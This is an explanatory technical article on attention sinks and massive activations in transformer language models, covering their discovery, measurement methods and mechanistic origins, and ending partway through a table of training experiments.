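# Attention sinks and massive activations as evidence of how language models divide their context

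## What attention sinks and massive activations are

Attention sinks and massive activations are two patterns found inside transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models. An attention sink is a token (a word or piece of a word) that receives far more attention from later tokens than its meaning explains. Very often it is the first token of the text, whatever that token is. A massive activation is one of a few coordinates in a token's internal vector whose values are orders of magnitude larger than the typical value. Sinks and massive activations usually occur on the same tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first survey of the subject, describes sinks as a persistent problem that occurs in many kinds of transformers and makes them harder to interpret.

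Sinks also tend to fall on full stops and line breaks, where a human reader would see a boundary. They may mark where a model divides its context, meaning all the text it is given, but judging whether they do requires some knowledge of how attention works.

### From text to attention weights

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, "tokenization" becomes "token" and "ization". An English token covers three or four characters on average. The vocabulary also includes control tokens, which don't represent text but mark structure, such as the end of a document. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of the input. Qwen models have no BOS token, so the first token is whatever the input starts with.

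The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Llama 2 7B, a model that Meta released in 2023. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update from a rescaled copy of it and adds the result:

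h_new = h + F(norm(h))

This running vector is the residual stream. Because the blocks only add to it, a huge value that an early block writes stays there until a later block adds its negative, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026).

An attention block contains several heads that work side by side. For every token, a head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. To decide how much token t should draw on an earlier token i, the head takes the dot product of t's query and i's key and divides by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. That gives a score s(t,i). A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output for token t is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

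a(t,i) = exp(s(t,i)) / Σ exp(s(t,j)), summed over all j ≤ t

output(t) = Σ a(t,i) · v(i), summed over all i ≤ t

A token's key determines how much attention weight it gets, and its value determines what it adds to the head's output at that weight. A token can therefore receive most of a head's attention and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

Both sums stop at t because the causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The model is trained to predict the next token, so it must not have access to that token in advance. Because of the mask, the first token is the only one that every token can attend to. It can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one in every head.

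Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total, so the weights are always positive and sum to one. A head must therefore distribute its full weight even when no token is relevant. If a query matches nothing in a text of 1,000 tokens and every score is 0, each token gets a weight of 0.001, and the output is an average of a thousand irrelevant values. If one token, the sink, has a score of 8 instead, it takes about 75% of the weight, since exp(8) is roughly 2,981 and the exponentials for the other 999 tokens add up to 999. Removing the sink makes the weights on all the remaining tokens grow about fourfold, which changes the head's output.

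### How the sinks came to light

Researchers noticed the pattern when removing early tokens from memory broke their models. A model generating text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token, and an obvious way to save memory is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent tokens and drops the oldest. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that with a sliding window, some models break down as soon as the first tokens leave the cache.

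Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. They ran Llama 2 13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with a window of 1,024 tokens, and perplexity was 5,158.07. When they kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it fell to 5.40. For most of the book, those first four tokens were thousands of tokens back and could hardly be relevant to the current passage. To check whether their meaning mattered anyway, Xiao and colleagues replaced the four tokens with line breaks. Perplexity was 5.60, so the model's performance depended mostly on having some tokens in the first positions and much less on which tokens they were.

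The same test on four other models, over 400,000 tokens of books, gave less uniform results:

| Perplexity with a sliding window | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Without their first tokens, Llama 2 and MPT collapse, while Pythia and Falcon only get worse. In three of the four models, keeping a single initial token is enough to restore performance. Keeping four is therefore a safe engineering choice and doesn't imply that a model has four sinks. Xiao and colleagues suspected that Llama 2 needs several because its developers inserted the start marker before cutting the training text into chunks, so each chunk began with a more or less random token.

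In attention maps averaged over 256 short sentences, the two lowest layers of Llama 2 7B attended mainly to nearby tokens, while the layers above them attended heavily to the first token. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to softmax, which forces a head to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful, and the first token is always visible. Their remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens alongside the sliding window, and with it the models stayed stable over 4 million tokens. Other tokens are still lost once they leave the window. On a continuous stream of easy science questions, the chat version of Llama 2 70B answered 0.12% correctly with a plain window and 91.37% with StreamingLLM, about the same as when it got the questions one at a time.

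MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a later account by the first author, explains that the name comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node that receives flow and passes none on. It also acknowledges that in 2019 researchers had found that BERT, an older language model from Google, directed a surprising share of its attention to full stops and to the token that separates two passages. By August 2025 OpenAI had built a learned substitute for the sink into every attention head of its open-weight gpt-oss models.

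### A few enormous numbers

After Xiao and colleagues studied attention weights, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They fed short sentences to Llama 2 7B and recorded every token's vector at a middle layer, about 40,000 numbers in all. The median magnitude was 0.2, while the four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.

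These values always occurred in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the same two tokens, the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. A text therefore had four massive activations, or two if it contained no full stop or line break. The values appeared abruptly in the output of the second layer and stayed almost constant until the thirtieth of the 32 layers. They also depended very little on the text. Across 100 long passages, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

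From the third layer on, most of the attention in Llama 2 7B went to the two tokens with massive activations, the first token and the first full stop. Sun and colleagues thus linked massive activations to sinks and showed that sinks can occur beyond the first position. The locations vary by model. In Llama 2 13B, only the first token had massive activations, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also appeared on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of". This fits poorly with the idea that sinks mark boundaries, because "of" doesn't mark the end of anything, and in Llama 2 7B only the first full stop is a sink.

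Attention sinks and massive activations were both discovered in models from 2023 or earlier, but they also occur in newer ones. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* documents both in Qwen3, a model family from 2025, much as in Llama 2. It also shows that a model trained with a different normalisation step keeps its sinks but loses nearly all of its massive activations. Sinks are a pattern in attention weights, while massive activations are very large values in the residual stream, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other.

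### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-tuned models

Most of this early work used plain text and base models, which are trained only to predict the next token. The models people talk to have had further training. Instruction-tuned models have learned to follow requests in a conversation, and reasoning-tuned models have learned to write a long chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer.

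*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model from the Allen Institute for AI and the Think and Instruct versions developed from it. The developers trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, followed by two shorter stages. They then trained each version on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning, where the rewards included some for answers that a program could check. The Instruct version writes no thinking trace and gives shorter replies. Comparing these related models is fairer than comparing two unrelated ones, but the base model has also been trained on instructions and thinking traces, which its developers deliberately included in the second stage of its training.

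Some models can serve as either "reasoning-tuned" or "instruction-tuned", depending on how the input is prepared. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages of further training for the largest models in the family. The first two train the model to reason at length, and the last two add the ability to answer directly, so a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Qwen later released separate Instruct and Thinking models as well, but Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models whose settings *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) lists, still has the switch.

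### How a conversation becomes one sequence

The chat template does that preparation, using a fixed set of markers to turn a conversation into tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to a widely used software library, explains that a chat is still one sequence of tokens, and that a chat model only continues it. The template labels each message with a role, usually system for standing instructions, user for the person, assistant for the model, and often tool for the output of a program that the model has called. The markers are a convention, and they differ even between two chat models tuned from the same Mistral 7B base. Mistral's own version puts a pair of instruction tags around each user message and no label on the replies, whereas Zephyr puts a role tag in front of every message.

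In the Qwen3 format, each turn of a conversation consists of an opening control token, a word for the role, a line break, the text, and a closing control token. A line break separates the turns. If the standing instruction is "Answer briefly." and the question is "What is 17 times 3?", the instruction goes in a turn labeled "system" and the question in a turn labeled "user". The template then adds the opening token, the word "assistant" and a line break, and the model writes the rest. It produces a tag that opens the reasoning, a trace such as "17 times 3 is 51", a tag that closes the reasoning, the answer "51", and the closing token.

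Qwen has no BOS token, so the first token of this conversation is part of the chat template, and that token is the most likely sink. Line breaks and control tokens also cluster at every boundary between messages, so a sink at a boundary could be caused by the change of speaker or just by a line break.

A message's role does not always match who wrote it, either. Qwen3 presents tool results as a special kind of user message. When the user switches reasoning off, the template writes an empty reasoning block into the assistant's turn, as Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) explains. The template also keeps only the reasoning that follows the latest real user message, so the model's earlier answers stay in the context without the reasoning behind them.

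The attention formula has no term for who wrote a token. A token the model has just produced goes through the same layers as one the user typed, and it gets its query, key and value in the same way. If a model distinguishes the two, it uses the markers, the style and content of the text, or some feature of the residual stream that it learned in training.

### What the sinks might show

The most basic question is whether attention sinks divide a context into parts at all. To do so, they would have to move when the boundaries move and cause the model to process the text on either side of a boundary differently. Finding sinks on punctuation or template markers is not enough to show this.

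Another question is whether sink placement distinguishes reasoning-tuned models from instruction-tuned ones. The template confounds this comparison because the two kinds of model usually receive different markers, so a sink may move because of the input rather than the training.

The last and most ambitious question is whether sinks show how a model treats text it wrote itself, and in particular whether it treats that text as if it came from outside. Template formatting is a confound here too. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* records, for the models it covers, the formatting that a template adds to earlier assistant messages but not to user or system messages. A model could distinguish its own messages by that formatting alone, without recognizing that it wrote them.

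## How sinks are detected and counted

Researchers need a rule for what counts as a sink before they can test whether sinks follow the boundaries in a text or differ between two kinds of model. Some measure the attention a token receives, and others look for characteristic vectors in the residual stream. These methods usually identify the same tokens but sometimes disagree completely, and the attention measures give different results for long and short texts.

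### Measuring attention

The sink score is the average attention that a token receives in one head. Number the tokens of a text from 0 to T − 1, and let a(t,k) be the weight that token t gives to token k. Then

sink score(k) = Σ a(t,k) / (T − k), summed over t from k to T − 1

The sum covers token k itself and every later token, because earlier tokens can't attend to it. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this form in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* and average it over the heads of a layer. They credit it to Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), but *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* divides by T, the full length of the text. The two versions agree for the first token, which was that paper's focus, but differ for later tokens. If token 900 of a 1,000-token text gets half the attention of every token from there on, its score is 0.5 in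 Wong and colleagues' version and 0.05 in the original. A search for sinks at message boundaries deep in a conversation therefore needs the newer version. Scores near the end of the text need some care because they average over very few tokens, and the last token's score is only the weight it gives to itself.

Both versions can miss a sink that receives attention from only part of a text. Suppose a line break at position 2,000 of a 10,000-token conversation opens a message of 500 tokens. Those 500 tokens give the line break 80% of their attention, and later tokens give it none. Averaged over the 8,000 tokens after the line break, its score is 500 × 0.8 / 8,000, or 0.05. Such a sink would be unusually good evidence that a model divides its context, but it would hardly be detectable unless the researcher computed the average separately for each message.

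Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turn the scores into a count. A head has a sink at token k if the score exceeds a threshold ε. For a model with L layers of H heads each, the metric is the share of heads that pass:

Sink(k, ε) = (number of heads with sink score(k) > ε) / (L · H)

Gu and colleagues set ε to 0.3. They acknowledge that no principle determines the best threshold, and chose one that was strict but not too sensitive to the length of the text. By this measure, the first token is a sink in 99.02% of the heads of Llama 3 8B. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a threshold of 0.8 and got 45.97% for Llama 3.1 8B. The two percentages can't be compared because the thresholds differ, though the threshold may not explain the whole gap, since the models and prompts differ too. The metric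 also doesn't measure how strong a sink is. A head with a score of 0.29 counts as having no sink, while heads with scores of 0.31 and 0.99 count the same.

The learned sink substitute in OpenAI's gpt-oss models takes up attention without being a token, so a head can put most of its attention weight there while every token's sink score stays low. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found a first-token sink in the middle layers of gpt-oss, so the substitute had not fully replaced it.

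### Measuring the residual stream

Searching attention weights takes a lot of compute. In a 10,000-token text, each head has about 50 million of them, while the residual stream has only 10,000 vectors per layer.

Sun and colleagues give what they call a loose definition of a massive activation, which is a value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same hidden state. The four largest values in Llama 2 7B easily meet both conditions. The fifth largest, 156.9, is only about 785 times the median, and they don't count it. This definition applies to single values, whereas an older criterion identifies outlier features, which are coordinates with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations.

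The magnitude criterion misses any sink that forms without massive activations, as in the model with altered normalisation described earlier. Checking only the early layers can also miss sinks. In DeepSeek-14B, a reasoning-tuned version of a Qwen model, Wong and colleagues found tokens that become sinks only at layer 22.

Wong and colleagues use direction instead of size. They first located sinks in reasoning traces by thresholding the attention weights, and noticed that the sinks' hidden states pointed in almost the same direction as the first token's. From then on they counted token t as a sink at a given layer if

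cos(h_t, h_0) = (h_t · h_0) / (|h_t| |h_0|) > 0.95

where h_t is the hidden state of token t and h_0 that of the first token. This is fast, but it works only if the first token is itself a sink, and it finds only sinks that resemble it. It also gives no indication of how much attention a token receives.

An experiment by Gu and colleagues shows how much the measures can differ. They gave models an input made of one random token repeated many times. In Llama and Mistral models, every copy then has the same hidden state, so every copy has massive activations and a cosine of exactly 1 with the first token. Both rules based on the residual stream would count every token as a sink. But the copies share the attention, so the threshold metric for the first token is 0%.

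Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) compared six detectors in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, a study of ten models that process images as well as text. They counted an image token as a sink if it received at least 100 times an equal share of attention and lay outside the object the question was about. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a random sink above a random ordinary image token, where guessing gives 50%. In the seven models with strong sinks, the length of the hidden-state vector scored 80% on average but only 25% in the worst model. The best detector was the cosine between a token's key and the key of the main text sink, after subtracting the average image key from both. It scored at least 99% in all seven.

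This supports using direction rather than size, although Zhang and colleagues compared keys and Wong and colleagues compared hidden states. A fixed cut-off is harder to defend because the median cosine of the sinks varied between models. It was 0.95 or higher in most of them but between 0.56 and 0.87 in Google's Gemma-4 family, where a cut-off of 0.95 would miss at least half of the sinks.

### How length changes the result

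Let a sink have a logit (the value that goes into softmax) of 6, and let all other tokens have a logit of 0. Since exp(6) is about 403, a token that can attend to the sink and n others gives the sink 403 / (403 + n) of its attention. If the sink is the first token, the results for texts of different lengths are:

| Other tokens in the text | Attention from the last token | Sink score | Counts as a sink at 0.3 | Counts as a sink at 0.8 |
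|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 86% | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| 200 | 67% | 0.81 | yes | yes |
| 1,000 | 29% | 0.50 | yes | no |
| 10,000 | 4% | 0.13 | no | no |

The model is the same in every row, but the sink disappears at about 220 tokens with a threshold of 0.8 and at about 2,800 with a threshold of 0.3. Gu and colleagues found that the metric also fell in real models as texts got longer, and fell more for stricter thresholds. They therefore recommend a fixed length and use 64 tokens. Others have kept the threshold of 0.3 and changed the length. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cut their texts at 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, and *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026), which adapts the metric to a model without softmax attention, uses 16 tokens.

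Differences in output length can greatly distort comparisons of sink strength between reasoning-tuned and instruction-tuned models, because reasoning-tuned models write long traces. If one model writes 10,000 tokens and the other 200, the first will seem to have a much weaker sink even if their weights are identical.

Very short texts inflate the score. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token receives a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third, and so on. These weights average 0.21 over 16 tokens, already close to the threshold of 0.3, and 0.07 over 64 tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) leaves out the first token's attention to itself for this reason. It gives the score for even attention as about 1/T for T tokens, or 0.6% for its 160 tokens, but that is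 the weight from the last token only. The average over all the tokens it includes is 2.9%, so a measured score of 50% is about 17 times the score for even attention, not 80 times as the paper states.

Dividing the sink's attention by an equal share, as Zhang and colleagues do, distorts the measurement in the opposite direction. In the example above, the last token gives the sink 55 times an equal share when there are 63 other tokens, 134 times when there are 200, and 388 times when there are 10,000. The sink seems to grow with length, and in the shortest text it fails the 100-fold test even though it takes 86% of the attention.

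### Looking only at position 0

The threshold metric works for any position, and *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) states it in that general form. But many studies report it only for the first token. Barbero and colleagues do so because sinks are by far the most common there. This choice is reasonable for a language model reading plain text but fails badly in other settings.

Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, studied Stable Diffusion 3, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step. It has no causal mask, so the first position has no special advantage. For every head and step, they found the position that received the most attention. They report that it was position 0 less than 0.1% of the time, although their layer-by-layer figures give a bound of 0.2% for two of the three layers. The top sinks were mostly between positions 4,016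 and 4,231, among the tokens of the text prompt. A threshold of 0.3 would have missed most of them even if it had been applied at the right position. In the layer with the strongest sinks, the top position received about 9.5% of a head's attention on average, which is still hundreds of times an equal share.

Looking for sinks only at position 0 can also mislead in language models, even though they have a causal mask. Most layers of Gemma-4 use a sliding window, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the question's tokens came too late in the prompt to attend to the text sink near the start. A few image tokens acted as sinks instead, receiving 63% to 81% of the attention that went to the image. When Zhang and colleagues shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted inside the window, between a third and half of the question's attention in those layers moved back to the text.

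Wu and Summa search every position for sinks. Every head has a position that receives the most attention, even if it has no sink, so the search must also require a minimum amount of attention. Rizwan and colleagues also measure the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when attention is concentrated, whatever the position. But as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out, entropy is also low in heads where each token attends to itself or to the token before it, so low entropy is a reason to inspect a head but doesn't establish that it has a sink.

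### What averages hide

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured a model that sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average across layers, but 83% in layer 21. An average can mislead even more when sinks exist in only a few layers. In gpt-oss, layers with a local window alternate with layers that can attend to the whole text, and the first-token sink rises and falls from one layer to the next, so a single average would not describe either type of layer.

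Averaging over heads has the same effect. If one head of 32 gives a line break 90% of its attention and the others give it 1% each, the layer's average is under 4%. The threshold metric counts that head, but only as 1 of 32. A plot of every head in every layer avoids both problems but is hard to summarise.

### Extra tokens at the start

Chat templates change the count. In DeepSeek-14B, Wong and colleagues found sinks at position 0, the BOS token, and at positions 1 and 2, which belong to the chat template. All three form in the same layer and last equally long, so they classify all three as primary sinks. Each model they tested on the same 30 reasoning traces had 30, 60 or 90 primary sinks, or one, two or three per trace. The Qwen2.5 models had one per trace, and DeepSeek's reasoning-tuned versions of Qwen had two or three. The extra sinks may just be additional opening tokens, so the higher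 totals alone don't show that reasoning training creates sinks.

Extra sinks also lower the score of the first one. In the example with 200 other tokens, suppose one of them also has a logit of 6. The first sink's share of the last token's attention then falls from 67% to 40%. The second sink also gets 40%, so the total share going to sinks rises to 80%.

Leaving out an expected token can have an even larger effect. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the BOS token always in the first position. With the same weights, the threshold metric was 90.84% when that token was present and 0.05% when it was absent.

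### Comparing two models fairly

A comparison between a reasoning-tuned and an instruction-tuned model needs at least these controls:

- Both models should read the same text. Letting each write its own answer changes the content and the length along with the model. Wong and colleagues avoided this by giving every model traces written by DeepSeek-14B.
- The text should have the same number of tokens for both. Models with different tokenizers split it differently, so it is easiest to compare models from one family.
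- The template should be the same, including any BOS token. One of the models may then see markers it was not trained on, so it is better to run both models with both templates. If the sinks change with the template and stay the same when only the weights change, the template is responsible.
- The formula and threshold should be the same, and the result should hold at more than one threshold. The search should cover all positions and report each layer separately.

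Even with these controls, a difference between two released models may have a cause other than reasoning training. Rizwan and colleagues trained four small models that differ only in architecture, because released models also differ in training data, size and training budget.

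## How a token becomes a sink

In most current models, a token becomes a primary sink in four steps. Early attention adds almost no information from other tokens to it, a feed-forward block gives it massive activations, normalisation reduces the resulting vector to a nearly constant pattern, and the queries of many heads match its key. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces this route, mainly in Llama and Qwen models. Later studies support parts of it, disagree about the feed-forward step, and show that models can also form sinks in other ways.

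### The isolation of the first token

Because the first token attends only to itself, each head just multiplies the token's normalised vector h by the head's value matrix and output matrix, and the attention block adds up the results:

attention output(first token) = Σ W_O · W_V · h, summed over all heads

These matrices are fixed after training, so the first token goes through the same linear map in every text. Sun and colleagues found that this map turns almost any token towards a particular direction, called the trigger direction, to which a later feed-forward block responds very strongly. They tested every token of the vocabulary in the first position in seven models, and between 98.40% and 99.93% of the tokens developed massive activations. The same tokens rarely did so in later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop massive activations in the first position were rare characters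 whose embeddings (the vectors a model starts from) had barely changed during training.

This also explains why every copy had massive activations in Gu and colleagues' repeated-token experiment. Averaging identical values gives the same result as attending to only one token.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain how a feed-forward block could detect the isolation. Later tokens average many value vectors that point in different directions and partly cancel, so their attention output is shorter. If every value vector has length 1 and a cosine of α with a common axis, the expected squared length of the output is

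α² + (1 − α²) · Σ p², summed over the squared attention weights p

For the first token, Σ p² and the length are both 1. With α = 0.6 and attention spread evenly over 64 tokens, the length is about 0.61. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a BOS token, Peng and colleagues measured 0.87 at position 0 and 0.59 at position 64.

They also report a more direct test, in which Li and colleagues prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens. This was enough to make the token a sink, whereas making its vector longer was not. The result suggests how sinks could mark real boundaries. If a model's early heads did not attend to anything before a new message, the message's first token would also be isolated and might become a sink.

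Isolation alone is not enough to make a token a sink in every model. When Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with a first-token sink fell only from 93.69% to 89.40%, and it hardly changed from the third layer on. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 87.45% to 1.87%. Peng and colleagues attribute Mistral's drop to sliding-window attention, which often leaves the first token outside the attention window, and conclude that Mistral's sink depends on the BOS embedding.

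### How delimiters imitate the first token

A full stop or line break can attend to earlier tokens, but in the early layers it attends mostly to itself. Sun and colleagues trace this to RMSNorm, the normalisation step in these models. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division gives all vectors the same length, but the gains make some longer than others, especially those whose large coordinates coincide with large gains. Delimiter embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of gains, so they come out unusually long, and many heads then give most of their weight to the delimiter's own position. Attention therefore applies nearly the same fixed linear map to the delimiter as to the first token, which turns the delimiter towards the same trigger direction.

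This account attributes the sink to the delimiter's embedding, not to the end of a sentence. A full stop in an abbreviation should therefore behave like one that ends a paragraph, if the tokenizer uses the same token for both. The account also predicts too many sinks. In Llama 2 7B, only the first full stop or line break has massive activations, even though later ones start from the same embedding.

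### The amplifying block

The feed-forward blocks of Llama and Qwen models compute

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · h) ⊙ (W_up · h))

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If it left every number unchanged, the output would be quadratic, and doubling h would quadruple it. Sun and colleagues found that this is roughly true for tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B. For the few output coordinates k that become massive, one direction s dominates the calculation:

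output(k) ≈ λ(k) · (s · h)² = λ(k) · d · cos²(s, h)

Here d is the number of coordinates in h, and λ(k) is a factor set by the weights. The second form follows because the normalised vector has length √d if we ignore the learned gains. With 4,096 coordinates, a vector unrelated to s has an average squared cosine with s of 1/4,096, so the output is about λ(k). A vector whose cosine with s is 0.5 gives an output 1,024 times as large.

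Only a few coordinates have a large λ(k), and they share nearly the same trigger direction s. Massive activations therefore occur in few coordinates, appear together, and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. They occur at only a few tokens because few tokens point in that direction.

The amplifier is the second layer's feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer's in Qwen3 8B. Most later blocks add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to the same coordinates.

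A quadratic amplifier makes the jump abrupt, but models can form large activations and sinks without one. Sun and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with three other kinds of blocks. The largest activation was 3,818 with the standard design, 688 when each feed-forward block was a single linear layer, and 637 when attention layers replaced the feed-forward blocks. In the last two, the values built up gradually over several layers. All the versions had sinks, and the three alternatives had more than the standard model.

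### From a huge vector to a fixed key

The next attention block first normalises the vector by dividing it by its root mean square. Suppose a token has 4,096 coordinates, with two at 2,000 and 1,000 and the rest at 0.2. Its root mean square is about 34.9, so the two large values become 57.2 and 28.6, and the others shrink to 0.006. Another token with values of 800 and 400 in the same two places also ends up with 57.2 and 28.6, and its other coordinates shrink to 0.014. Normalisation has removed the difference in size and nearly everything specific to either token. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of different tokens with massive activations had cosine similarities close to 1 with each other after the amplifying block, though not before it.

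Because a key is a linear function of this normalised vector, only the weights for those few coordinates matter. The sink's key is therefore almost the same in every text and varies in just one or two dimensions. Whether a head has a sink depends on its queries. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, so the sink gets a higher score almost regardless of the content.

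Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a t-SNE plot, which can distort distances. An experiment that varied head size is better evidence. If a sink requires separating its key from all the others, that should be easier in heads with more dimensions. With the total number of dimensions across heads held constant, a model with 512 heads of 8 dimensions had sinks in 11.0% of its heads, while one with 32 heads of 128 dimensions had them in 46.0%.

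### One layer or one channel

A later study, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), locates the amplifying step in a single "Massive Emergence Layer". In Qwen3-4B, the study's main case, the jump came in layer 7 for inputs from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000. Across ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Phi and DeepSeek families, it came between layers 2 and 7.

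For Qwen3-8B, their result agrees with that of Sun and colleagues. The findings for Llama 3.1 8B are less clear. Shi and colleagues place the jump in layer 6 of the base model and layer 7 of the instruction-tuned one, while Peng and colleagues found that the first token's vector had already settled into a fixed direction after two layers. Where the jump occurs may depend on how one defines it.

Shi and colleagues add that the normalisation just before the amplifying feed-forward block also matters. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector is concentrated in the coordinates where the normalisation's gains are largest, so it enters the block with a much larger norm than the other tokens' vectors. When they removed the normalisation, massive activations still appeared but were much smaller. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, massive activations still emerged in the middle layers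 and then faded. Some other part of the model must have produced them, which fits poorly with the idea that a single layer is responsible.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, propose a narrower trigger, one coordinate of the amplifier's input that they call the gating channel. They began by comparing the first token's vector before and after SiLU, to test whether the function leaves its input almost unchanged. If it does, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths should both be close to 1.

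| Model | Amplifying layer | Gating channel | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 717 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that only Llama 2 7B approximately meets the condition. The DeepSeek model comes nearly as close, so the number of models that meet it is debatable, but QwQ and Qwen2.5 clearly don't. Sun and colleagues had demonstrated the condition for Llama 2 7B and noted that other models differ in the details.

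The gating-channel account doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose one input coordinate has a large value x. SiLU leaves the hidden units (the intermediate numbers in the block) that x makes strongly positive almost unchanged, and reduces those it makes strongly negative to nearly zero. Each remaining unit contributes a product of two terms that both grow with x, so the output again grows with x². In Llama 3.2 1B, a single hidden unit out of 8,192 dominates this output, and its outgoing weights already have the pattern of the massive activations. In the other five models, two or three units together dominate the output.

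The two explanations are similar, because a single coordinate is a special case of a direction. If both are right about Llama 2 7B, its trigger direction should lie largely along coordinate 310, which would be easy to check.

Mao and colleagues tested the channel in Llama 3.2 1B. In a sequence of five random tokens, the first token had a value of 8.8 in channel 894 and values below 2 in magnitude in every other channel. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.1 in channel 894. The researchers then fed the block random vectors that represented no text. Moving the largest number into channel 894 produced massive activations of up to about 400, but moving it into channel 0 or channel 1742 did not.

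### Whether massive activations cause sinks

The same group also overwrote channel 894 for the first token only, while the model read ten ordinary sentences, and measured that token's sink score in the next layer. The score was 0.89 with the channel at its original value of about 8.8. When they set the channel to −7.5 or lower, the massive activations disappeared and the score fell to about 0.46, so massive activations contribute a lot to the sink in this model. Part of the remaining score may be due to the sentences being short, since evenly spread attention gives the first token a score of 0.29 in a text of ten tokens.

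In this experiment, the score stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including zero, which is an ordinary value for this channel. This counts against the single-channel explanation, because a sink that required a large positive value there should have weakened much earlier. Either the rest of the first token's vector can also trigger the amplifier, or the sink can survive without the trigger.

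Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations cause sinks. Their method, WeMask, zeroes the coordinates with the largest gains in the first token's input to attention. This weakened the sink but did not remove it. However, they also saw a sink in layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the layer where massive activations emerge, even though attention there runs before the feed-forward block that creates them. They attribute this sink to the stable direction that the first token's vector already had by then. If so, heads need a recognisable direction, and massive activations are only one way to provide it.

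Training experiments by Sun and colleagues support this reading. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the recipe at a time:

| Change to the standard recipe | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
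| A bounded function applied to each coordinate instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| No weight decay | 33.8% | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 on | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

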